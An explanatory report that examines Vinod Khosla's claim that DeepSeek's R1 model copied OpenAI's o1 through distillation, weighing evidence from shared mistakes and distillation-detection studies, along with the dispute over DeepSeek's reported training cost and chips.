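# Vinod Khosla's reaction to DeepSeek R1 and his claim that it copied OpenAI

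## What Khosla posted and what he was reacting to

In late January 2025, Vinod Khosla, an American venture capitalist and early investor in OpenAI, accused the Chinese AI company DeepSeek of copying OpenAI's technology. DeepSeek had just released its R1 model, which rivalled OpenAI's o1. Khosla wrote on X that DeepSeek "makes the same mistakes O1 makes", and took this as "a strong indication the technology was ripped off". Browne and Butts quoted the sentence in their CNBC report, *DeepSeek’s AI claims have shaken the world*, and noted that Khosla had posted it "without giving more details". In the post, he did not identify the mistakes or explain how DeepSeek had supposedly copied OpenAI.

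Khosla had posted by 30 January, the date on Newsio's *DeepSeek’s AI claims have shaken the world* (2025), a copy of the CNBC report. Another clue to the date comes from X's community notes, which are short comments by volunteers on other people's posts. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2025) preserves one from 30 January that defends somebody's post about DeepSeek. The note's writer took the post to mean "jury-rigged code that was ripped off of o1", with some optimisations added. X encodes the time of posting in each post's identification number, and this post's number gives 06:02 UTC on 30 January, just after 10 p.m. on the 29th in California.

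The archive does not name the author of that post, so we can say only that Khosla probably wrote it. If he did, he posted it late on the day OpenAI aired its own suspicions, almost certainly after OpenAI did. He must also have written more than the sentence CNBC quoted, since the volunteer was arguing over what the post meant by "hack", a word not in that sentence.

A looser version of his claim circulated in India. The Mainstream's *Vinod Khosla, Indian-American billionaire, claims DeepSeek is copying technology from competitors* quotes him as saying there was "a strong possibility that the technology was copied". This looks like a paraphrase presented as a quotation. "Possibility" is also weaker than "indication", and the CNBC wording is the one to judge him by.

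### Khosla and his stake in OpenAI

Khosla co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and later founded the investment firm Khosla Ventures, an investor in OpenAI, according to the author's note to his opinion piece *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. The Free Press Journal's *'My Investment In OpenAI Has No Impact On My Opinions'* reports that he invested in 2019, when OpenAI was a non-profit.

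Khosla told Lazarus (2026), in *OpenAI's original VC bet*, that he invested $50 million in OpenAI at a valuation of $1 billion, which bought about 5% of an organisation with no clear way of making money. It was twice as large as any initial investment he had made in 40 years. He sent his fund's investors a letter of apology, saying he knew how "foolhardy" the deal looked but was going ahead anyway. He said he invested partly to keep Chinese AI from dominating the West. By March 2026, Lazarus estimated that the stake was worth billions.

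Khosla therefore stood to lose a good deal if a cheap Chinese model could do what OpenAI's best models did. When people raised the OpenAI stake with him on another occasion, he said it had no impact on his opinions, according to a headline in The Free Press Journal. That may well be true, and he could be right about DeepSeek despite the stake. But his post gives no evidence that readers can check, so they have to rely on his judgement, which the stake gives them reason to doubt.

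### What o1 and R1 are

Both models started out as large language models, programs that learn to predict text from a huge collection of it. Developers call this first and largest stage pre-training. Further training can then turn the result into a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives its answer. Given a hard counting problem, an ordinary language model may produce a number straight away, while a reasoning model will typically split the problem into cases, work through them, and go back over any step that looks wrong before answering.

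OpenAI and DeepSeek used broadly the same method. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* describes OpenAI as starting with a conventional model, perhaps its own GPT-4o, and training it further to sustain long chains of reasoning without error. DeepSeek did the same with V3, a language model it had released in December 2024.

Much of R1's extra training was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and the training procedure rewards good ones, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. This lets the model improve by trial and error instead of by imitating human-written text. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told The Verge, in an article that TechYes reproduces, that R1's efficiency came from reinforcement learning on the chain of thought and more economical pre-training.

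OpenAI showed o1 users only a brief summary of the model's chain of thought, while DeepSeek showed R1's in full. In *On DeepSeek’s r1*, Zvi Mowshowitz called this full display the best part of the model. Second Thoughts adds that seeing the raw steps makes it easier to find where the model went wrong and to get a better answer from it.

DeepSeek also released R1 with open weights. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and V3 has 671 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and modify it. OpenAI and its American rival Anthropic kept their weights private, so outside programs could reach their models only through an API, a paid interface that takes in questions and sends back answers.

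Journalists usually described R1 as "open source", which is a little generous, since DeepSeek did not release the model's training data. But Schwartz and Garfinkle (2025) noted in *After pouring billions into AI, venture capital faces a reckoning with DeepSeek* that the company disclosed far more about R1's training than OpenAI had about its reasoning models' training.

Khosla's charge involves distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it takes on some of the other's abilities. A developer sends many questions to the stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This requires only API access, not the stronger model's weights or code. Newsio (2025) describes distillation as a way to get a smaller model out of a larger one, and says it can let a small team with very little money build an advanced system. Making a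 smaller model is the usual purpose, but the method doesn't require it.

Khosla did not use the word "distillation" in the sentence CNBC quoted. "Ripped off" could mean distillation, stolen code, or simply following a method that OpenAI had already shown to work. Stealing code would be a crime, whereas following a proven method is ordinary competition. Browne and Butts put his remark next to OpenAI's complaint about distillation, and most readers have since taken it in that sense. That is the most natural interpretation, but the quoted sentence does not confirm it.

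### From the release to the post

Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, set up DeepSeek only in 2023. The company released R1 on Monday 20 January 2025, a public holiday in the United States. It reported results comparable to o1's on standard tests, including competition mathematics (AIME 2024), programming contests (Codeforces) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

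The prices were further apart than the scores. Browne and Butts compared what the two companies charged per million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes:

| | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | $15.00 | $60.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 |

R1 was about 27 times cheaper than o1 for both input and output. The output price matters more for a reasoning model, because the chain of thought counts as output and can run to thousands of tokens. A 1,000-token question that led to 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer would have cost about 62 cents with o1 and a little over 2 cents with R1. Anyone with suitable hardware could also download the weights and run the model without paying DeepSeek.

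For several days the news stayed mostly within the industry. On Friday 24 January Khosla's son Neal posted an attack on DeepSeek that is often misattributed to his father. On Sunday the 26th the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. DeepSeek's free app reached the top of Apple's App Store chart.

The markets reacted on Monday 27 January, a week after the release. Nvidia, which makes most of the advanced chips that AI companies train on, lost nearly $600 billion, or 17% of its market value, and the Nasdaq index fell 3%. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI accuses China of stealing its content* (2025) called Nvidia's loss the largest one-day drop for any US stock. The previous record was also Nvidia's, a loss of $279 billion the September before. Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik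 moment’*, attributed the selling to the fear that if a company could build a model this good without tens of thousands of the latest chips at full price, Nvidia's customers might not need so many. The same possibility threatened the companies that had raised billions to buy those chips, including OpenAI.

OpenAI's responses varied. Tom's Hardware (2025) quotes a post dated 28 January in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called R1 "an impressive model", particularly for the price, and said it was "legit invigorating" to have a new competitor. He did not suggest in the post that DeepSeek had taken anything.

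Joshua Kushner, whose firm Thrive Capital was one of OpenAI's main backers, was less gracious. He rarely posted on X, but by the afternoon of the 28th he had criticised "pro America" technologists there for supporting a Chinese model that "was trained off of leading U.S. frontier models". Schwartz and Garfinkle, who reported the post, asked Thrive for comment and got no reply. Kushner's charge was more specific than Khosla's because he named training on American models as the offence, but it was also broader because he referred to several models and did not single out o1.

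On Wednesday the 29th, OpenAI told CNBC that it was reviewing reports that DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used outputs from OpenAI's models. Khosla's post probably followed that night.

Within about two days, OpenAI and two of its investors had all suggested that DeepSeek had built on American models without permission. Their statements are not three independent pieces of evidence, because all three parties had money at risk and the other two had probably already spoken by the time Khosla wrote. Khosla added a reason, the shared mistakes, and this is the part of his post that other people can test.

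### Who said the cost was fake

Vinod Khosla's name also comes up in the dispute over DeepSeek's training cost, which the company had put at $5.6 million for V3, largely because he is confused with his son Neal. On 24 January, Neal Khosla posted that DeepSeek was "a ccp state psyop + economic warfare", meaning a psychological operation by the Chinese Communist Party, meant to make American AI unprofitable. He claimed that the company was "faking the cost was low" to justify a low price, in the hope that everyone would switch and American AI would suffer. He ended with a warning not to take the bait. Hetzner reproduces the post in full, under Neal Khosla's name and account.

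The error appeared almost immediately. TBPN Digest's *DeepSeek R1 explained* (2025), a written summary of a technology podcast from the same day, attributes the words to "Khosla Ventures partner Vinod Khosla". It also spells "psyop" as "SIOP", which suggests that a person or transcription program was working from speech and filled in the name of the more famous Khosla.

Vinod Khosla is not known to have questioned the training cost in any post. The reports that quote him on copying attribute the doubts about cost to others. Browne and Butts cite Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, who calls the figure "bogus". The Mainstream attributes the scepticism to the research firm Bernstein. Fortune (2025) found more doubters on the day of the market fall, including Ted Mortonson of the investment bank Baird, who did not believe that DeepSeek could have built its model on the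 reduced-capacity chips it said it had used. Khosla may have shared these suspicions, but there is no evidence that he voiced them.

The attribution matters because the two posts fit together poorly. Neal Khosla complained that the low cost was a lie. His father's claim, if he meant distillation, would help explain how the cost could be low, since a company that trains on a stronger model's answers avoids some of the work of finding out how to produce good ones. One person could believe both that DeepSeek copied and that it understated its spending, but neither Khosla is on record as arguing that.

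## Whether shared mistakes show copying

Khosla reasoned that because R1 made the same mistakes as o1, DeepSeek had probably taken OpenAI's technology. Shared mistakes can be good evidence of copying. When two pupils hand in the same strange wrong answer, a teacher suspects cheating, because there are many ways to get a question wrong and pupils working alone would seldom make the same mistake. But if both learned from the same faulty textbook, the matching answers are much weaker evidence of cheating.

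Shared mistakes are evidence of copying only to the extent that they are more likely under distillation than under independent training. Statisticians call the ratio of these two probabilities the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the initial odds of copying by this ratio gives the updated odds.

How strongly shared mistakes suggest copying depends on how often independently trained models also show them, a base rate Khosla did not mention. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a tester starts out thinking there is a 25% chance that DeepSeek distilled o1, which is odds of 1 to 3. Suppose also that, if DeepSeek did, an afternoon with both models would turn up striking shared mistakes 90% of the time. If independently trained models showed such mistakes only 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 9, and finding them would raise the odds to 3 to 1, a 75% chance of distillation. If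 independent models showed them 60% of the time, the ratio would be 1.5 and the chance would rise only to 33%.

There were other reasons to start with a figure above 25%. Bicheno (2025), in *DeepSeek suspected of ripping off OpenAI models*, called distillation an obvious technique for a company trying to catch up with limited computing power. That is a fair reason to suspect DeepSeek, but it doesn't make the shared mistakes stronger evidence of copying.

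### How often separately built models make the same mistakes

Language models in general often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. One dataset covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, so models guessing at random among those would agree a third of the time. On average they agreed 60% of the time. In another dataset of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, chance agreement was 12.7% and actual agreement was 42.3%.

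Agreement also rose with accuracy, even between models from different companies. In the first dataset, the researchers' regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. Coming from the same company added only about two percentage points. R1 and o1 were both among the strongest models of their day, so we should expect them to share many mistakes.

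Near-total agreement would be stronger evidence of copying. When two of Meta's Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, and one of them appears to build on the other. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A similar figure for R1 and o1 would be hard to explain innocently, but Khosla gave no figure.

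Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Accurate models agree a lot simply because they are usually right: two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the agreement they would expect from independent models of the same accuracy, and scaled the result:

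similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models would, and the maximum score is 1. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group, partly to keep distillation from distorting the result. Similarity still rose with accuracy.

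Neither study gives the exact base rate for Khosla's claim. Both relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, whereas people trying out R1 mostly asked open ones, and neither set out to compare R1 with o1. We also can't be sure that the models were independent. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, suspect that developers have already distilled most leading models from one another. If so, some of that 60% agreement comes from copying. Shared mistakes would then be stronger evidence of copying in general, but weaker evidence that DeepSeek had done anything its competitors had not.

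Two models can also share a mistake without either developer using the other's product. Developers train on much of the same web text, so a misconception that is common online ends up in all their training data. That text now includes many ChatGPT answers that people have posted, and a model trained on them can pick up ChatGPT's mistakes. Similar training methods may also leave similar weaknesses, for example on tasks where a program cannot easily check answers and reward the good ones.

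Some of R1's mistakes were probably common among language models, and such mistakes don't point to o1 in particular. Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *On DeepSeek's r1*, includes the heading "r1 Makes Traditional Silly Mistakes".

### Tests on DeepSeek's models

No published study appears to have compared R1's and o1's wrong answers question by question, which is the comparison needed to test Khosla's claim. A researcher could do this without much difficulty by putting a few thousand questions to both models, keeping those that both got wrong, counting the matching answers, and then comparing other strong models with o1 in the same way as controls. If R1 matched o1 on 80 of 100 shared errors and the controls matched it on 60, Khosla would have a serious argument. An impression from casual use is much weaker evidence, because people notice matching mistakes and forget the rest.

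The closest thing to such a comparison measures how similar whole answers are. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rate from 1 to 5 how closely other models' answers to mathematics problems resembled those of o1-preview, an early version of o1.

| Model | Developer | Similarity to o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 4.679 |
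| o1-mini | OpenAI | 4.676 |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | 4.665 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 4.498 |
| Gemini 2.0 thinking | Google | 4.425 |
| GLM-zero-preview | Zhipu AI | 4.016 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 3.850 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek | 3.653 |

R1 scored slightly higher than OpenAI's own models, but the measure gave a low score in a known case of one model being trained on another's outputs. DeepSeek made the last model in the table by openly training a version of Alibaba's Qwen on R1's outputs, yet it scored only 3.770 when Lee and colleagues compared it with R1. A high score therefore seems to be weak evidence of who trained on whom. The scores also mix right answers with wrong ones, and good solutions to a mathematics problem tend to look alike.

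The same researchers used adversarial prompts to get models to misstate who had made them. R1 misidentified itself as another company's model in 29% of attempts, and V3 did so in 25%. Without the prompts that mentioned such an identity, the rates were 5% and 7%. Since R1 and V3 had similar rates, the errors probably came from V3's training rather than from any use of o1 in turning V3 into R1. Chatbot text from the web could have caused them.

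The most direct test came in July 2026 from Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI. Their method compares a model with an older model from the same family. They collect answers from each candidate teacher and measure how much more probability the newer model assigns to those answers than the older one does. The candidate whose answers gain the most probability is the most likely teacher.

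The method picked the right teacher for all 19 small models that the researchers had trained on the outputs of known teachers. It also picked R1, out of ten candidates, for seven public models that had learned from R1. Deciding whether a model had any teacher at all was harder. A cut-off that was right in 85.5% of the researchers' own test cases was right in only 53.6% of the cases built on public models, although it did much better once the researchers recalibrated it on similar models.

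For R1, the researchers used DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller DeepSeek model, as the older relative. The method ranked o1 near the top of the candidates, along with QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model Alibaba released in November 2024.

The researchers also tested whether R1 shared a stylistic trait with OpenAI's models. OpenAI's o1 and o3 use characters outside the basic English keyboard set unusually often, and models trained on their outputs do too. R1 scored 0.937 on the researchers' measure of this trait. Four models they had trained on o1's outputs scored between 0.057 and 0.073, and the highest-scoring model with no expected link to o1 scored 0.037.

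This is the best public evidence for Khosla's conclusion, but it is far from proof, and it appeared 18 months after his post and does not concern mistakes. R1's score is about 13 times that of models that certainly learned from o1, which suggests that something else is inflating it. The most obvious possible cause is the use of a small early model as R1's older relative, because the comparison then includes everything DeepSeek changed between the two. It is also hard to tell with this method whether o1's style reached R1 directly, through web pages, or through a model such as QwQ.

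The method also depends on seeing the teacher's chain of thought. When the researchers hid R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, the method failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any model trained on it. OpenAI hides o1's reasoning, which the researchers say tends to make the method understate o1's influence, so a real link could be stronger than the ranking suggests. They call their results on R1 a preliminary exploration and the character test "a cue rather than standalone evidence".

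### What DeepSeek could have copied

Theft of code or weights is the easiest reading of "ripped off" to set aside, because no public evidence supports it. OpenAI complained about the use of its outputs. DeepSeek has published R1's weights, so OpenAI could compare them with its own, but it has not announced a match.

DeepSeek did follow OpenAI's lead on method, in that o1 had already shown that training a model to reason at length worked. But OpenAI had not published how it trained o1. DeepSeek's researchers described their own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They applied reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, which had only been pre-trained, to produce a first model called R1-Zero.

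In each round, the model writes 16 attempts at a question. A program gives each attempt a reward, mainly for a correct final answer. The training procedure then compares each reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely in future and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts at a question are correct and get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions.

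This loop doesn't require answers from another company's model. But reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model already produces occasionally, and Guo and colleagues credit V3's pre-training, which contained a lot of worked reasoning, with making good attempts possible. If OpenAI's outputs helped R1 reason, they could have done so during pre-training.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in further stages. Its researchers collected several thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and language models rewrite them in a more natural style, and trained V3's base model on the rewritten solutions. After another round of reinforcement learning, they used the improved model to generate more training examples. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study, reports that DeepSeek generated about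 600,000 of these and added 200,000 examples on tasks other than reasoning. A last round of reinforcement learning produced R1.

These later stages offered more opportunities to use outside material, and outsiders have only DeepSeek's word for what went into them. Still, o1's reasoning would have been hard to copy because the full text of it was hidden. Anyone using the model in the normal way would have collected its final answers and little of the process behind them. In January 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, told Fox News that distillation lets one model "essentially mimic the reasoning process" of another, as Gizmodo reported. DeepSeek could have trained on o1's final answers, or on the full outputs of ordinary models such as GPT-4o. Either would count as distillation, but neither would have directly provided o1's way of reasoning.

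### Accusations and denials, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, according to Gizmodo. Bloomberg reported at the same time that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, was also investigating. Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they thought might be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024. The timing would fit R1's development, but neither company published logs or said that the data came from o1.

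In April 2025 the House of Representatives' select committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation to build its model. OpenAI had told the committee that DeepSeek employees got past its safeguards and extracted reasoning from its models. If that is right, hiding the chain of thought was less of an obstacle to copying than it appears. But the committee relied on OpenAI's account, so its conclusion adds little independent support for the copying claim.

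DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when Nature published a revised version of the R1 paper. Guo and colleagues state in the paper that they trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. They admit that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers" and that the model may have learned from them indirectly. They deny deliberately adding such text in the last phase of pre-training. DeepSeek also told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

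The concession matters for Khosla's argument because it means that R1 could have picked up some of OpenAI's mistakes even if DeepSeek never sent OpenAI a question. But the written denial covers only pre-training. DeepSeek also reused some of V3's fine-tuning examples for R1, and the paper does not fully explain where those came from.

OpenAI renewed the charge in February 2026, telling Congress in a memo reported by Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its AI by distilling American models. The same month, Anthropic published a report accusing DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. Rawat and colleagues note that Anthropic's detection methods rely on signals such as request records and links between internet addresses. These can be much better evidence than similar answers because they show who asked for what, but only the company that runs the model can see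 them in full. Anthropic's accusation also concerns Claude, so it cannot show that R1 learned from o1.

OpenAI's next detailed accusation was against another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September 2026, describes an effort, first seen that July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI said the operators had not broken its encryption or compromised a database. Ruberry's (2026) *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* identifies that company as Moonshot, another Chinese developer.

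On 28 October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September, to train their latest models. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) names DeepSeek's model as V4.1-Flash 1017, an upgrade from 17 October. None of the three companies had commented by 29 October, according to a Thai wire story on the news site RYT9.

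If the report is accurate, DeepSeek was distilling OpenAI's models in the autumn of 2026, which makes it somewhat more plausible that it had done so before. But V4.1-Flash 1017 came out almost 21 months after R1 and drew on a model that did not exist when Khosla wrote his post.

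## Whether the reported training cost was believable

Critics made three separate claims about DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million. Some thought the company had invented the figure, and others thought it was hiding the chips it had used. A third group accepted the figure but objected that it left out most of DeepSeek's spending. The third claim has the best evidence, partly because DeepSeek itself had admitted the omission.

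### Where the figure came from

DeepSeek published the figure in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), about a month before it released R1. It is the computing cost of V3, the base for R1, although McKenna (2025), in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, gave it as the cost of R1. DeepSeek counted V3's GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one AI chip running for one hour, and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2:

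2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

Pre-training accounted for almost all of the reported cost. On a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, each trillion tokens of text took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 2,664,000 GPU-hours, or a little under two months. Two short stages followed, one to let the model handle longer texts and one to turn it into a usable assistant.

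The $2 hourly rate is an accounting convention. According to *DeepSeek Debates*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so it was probably not charged by the hour.

DeepSeek first gave a cost for R1 in the Nature version of *DeepSeek-R1*, in September 2025. The added training took 147,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek again priced at $2 each.

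| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating fine-tuning examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The final training runs for the whole model therefore cost about $5.9 million. R1 started from V3's base model and did not need V3's post-training, but excluding that step lowers the total by only $10,000. The R1 figure does not include preparatory experiments on a smaller model, for which DeepSeek used older A100 chips.

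The new figure of $294,000 for R1 also caused some confusion, because it leaves out foundational training, which DeepSeek had already paid for with V3. A Reuters story carried by CTV News set the figure beside a 2023 remark by Sam Altman that "foundational model training" had cost OpenAI "much more" than $100 million. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* added the costs of V3 and R1 together and noted that the total was still well below the tens of millions that rival models are thought to have cost.

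### Whether DeepSeek made the number up

Palmer Luckey called the reported cost "bogus". He wrote on X on 28 January that a Chinese hedge fund was pushing it "to slow investment in American AI startups", according to IBTimes UK's *Palmer Luckey Accuses DeepSeek Of Lying About AI Model Costs*. FOX Business' *Tech mogul doubts DeepSeek claims, says US media fell for 'CCP propaganda'* reports that he also accused the US media that day of "mindlessly" repeating DeepSeek's claims. Neal Khosla had made a similar charge four days earlier. Both men offered a motive for lying, which is not evidence that the number is wrong.

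A better test is to estimate how much computing a model like V3 should need. DeepSeek published the design and the weights, so outsiders can do most of the calculation.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its parameters sit in separate blocks called experts, and only a few experts process any given token. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 256 experts, eight of which are used for each token, plus one that processes every token. As a result, only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters are active for each token. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which are slower to process and take up more memory.

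The research group Epoch AI used these details to check the figure. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI assumed that an H800 can perform up to 1.5 × 10¹⁵ such operations a second. To finish in the reported time, DeepSeek's chips would have had to run at about 23% of their maximum speed. This is unimpressive, and Epoch AI thought the puzzle was why the run had cost so much. This was partly because V3's experts are spread across different chips, which constantly exchange data. By Epoch AI's estimate, this traffic could easily have taken longer than the 55-day run if DeepSeek had not found ways to overlap it with computation and move much of it onto faster links.

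Understating the cost would normally make the chips appear implausibly fast in this calculation. If the true number of GPU-hours had been ten times higher, the chips would have run at about 2% of their maximum speed, which would be remarkably wasteful for such a capable team.

DeepSeek could still have lied about how much text it used. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that outsiders can verify the model's size but not how many tokens it was trained on. Doubling the number of tokens would raise the pre-training cost only to about $10.7 million. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) found the token count reasonable because a common rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter, gives 13.4 trillion. The paper's general formulas for training cost then predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported.

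The figure also looks ordinary next to other developers' costs. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that took the American institute Ai2 about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, that would cost $2.75 million. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 6.1 trillion training tokens for the closely related Olmo 3.1. V3 therefore needed about 2.8 times as much computation as Olmo but cost about twice as much, and its use of 8-bit arithmetic could plausibly explain the difference.

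R1's added cost is harder to check, but it also looks reasonable. Before DeepSeek published its figure, Epoch AI had guessed about $1 million, assuming that each training step covered 1,024 questions, but DeepSeek later reported only 32. *Buy versus Build an LLM* puts the reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, another Chinese reasoning model, at $530,000 for three weeks on 512 H800s. R1-Zero and R1 together used the same number of H800s for under 12 days.

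According to Schwartz and Garfinkle, Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, also thought the reported cost was potentially viable after reading DeepSeek's technical reports. She added that many of the large American companies' chips were "just sitting around", because well-funded companies had little need to use them fully.

In January 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) quoted internal Nvidia records that also gave 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3. The records are weaker confirmation than they seem, because the quoted sentence matches one in the abstract of DeepSeek's own report almost word for word, and Nvidia's staff may have copied it. The committee's finding that Nvidia engineers helped DeepSeek train efficiently is more useful, because it makes the low number easier to believe.

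### Whether DeepSeek used banned chips

Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that his "understanding" was that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips and could not talk about them because of US export controls. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview. Neither gave evidence in the remarks that McKenna reports.

DeepSeek does not appear to have answered Wang directly. According to Fortune (2025), it had already described its hardware as 10,000 A100s obtained before the export controls, and H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with them. Nvidia called the computing behind DeepSeek's work "fully export control compliant" in a statement on 27 January, as Business Standard (2025) reported.

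Wang was probably wrong about the number of H100s but may have been right that DeepSeek had some. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, but that only about 10,000 were H100s and about 10,000 were H800s. The rest seem to have been H20s, which Nvidia could still sell in China. Amodei, who had repeated the claim about 50,000 H100s in interviews, corrected himself in his essay. He added that H800s were legal until October 2023, but export controls had covered H100s since their release, so somebody must have smuggled any H100s that DeepSeek had.

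US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s acquired after the controls took effect. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The officials published no proof, but Nvidia's assurances look less credible now. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, writes that Nvidia's chief executive insisted for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

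In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported that numerical traces in the weights of DeepSeek's newest models match Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US restricts. Traces in DeepSeek's earlier models match Nvidia's Hopper chips. This fits the company's account of V3 but cannot settle the argument with Wang, because H800s and H100s are both Hopper chips.

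If DeepSeek had used smuggled chips, that would matter a great deal for export controls, but it would barely change the $5.6 million estimate. An H800 has the same computing power as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, so a secret run on H100s would have taken a similar number of GPU-hours, or somewhat fewer. DeepSeek could also have owned 50,000 chips and trained V3 on 2,048 of them, about 4%.

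### What the figure left out

DeepSeek's report states that the $5.6 million excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to measure its effect. Gavin Baker, who runs investments at the hedge fund Atreides Management, quoted the exclusion on X. He thought a $6 million run could produce a model as good as R1 only if the developer had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research and had access to much larger computing clusters.

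Others soon made the same objection. Analysts at Bernstein called the figure misleading because it left out research, experiments and infrastructure (Khan, 2025, *DeepSeek was not built for $5 million*). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the claim that DeepSeek had spent under $6 million "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*). He said the company seemed to have given only the cost of the final training round. These criticisms are true, but they apply more to the headlines than to DeepSeek, which had disclosed the exclusion when it published the figure.

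Estimates of the costs left out of the reported figure vary widely because they cover different expenses. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, a member of Ai2's Olmo team guesses that experiments for V3's pre-training used two to four times as much computing as the reported run. At $2 per GPU hour, that would be another $11 million to $22 million. The same article puts the cost of running the whole company for a year at closer to $500 million.

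Later evidence from other companies supports the general point. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three developers spent on final runs with their total spending on computing for research and development. Final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share fell in that range, a $5.9 million final run would imply a total of $26 million to $61 million. This estimate is rough because those shares cover all the models a company released over about a year.

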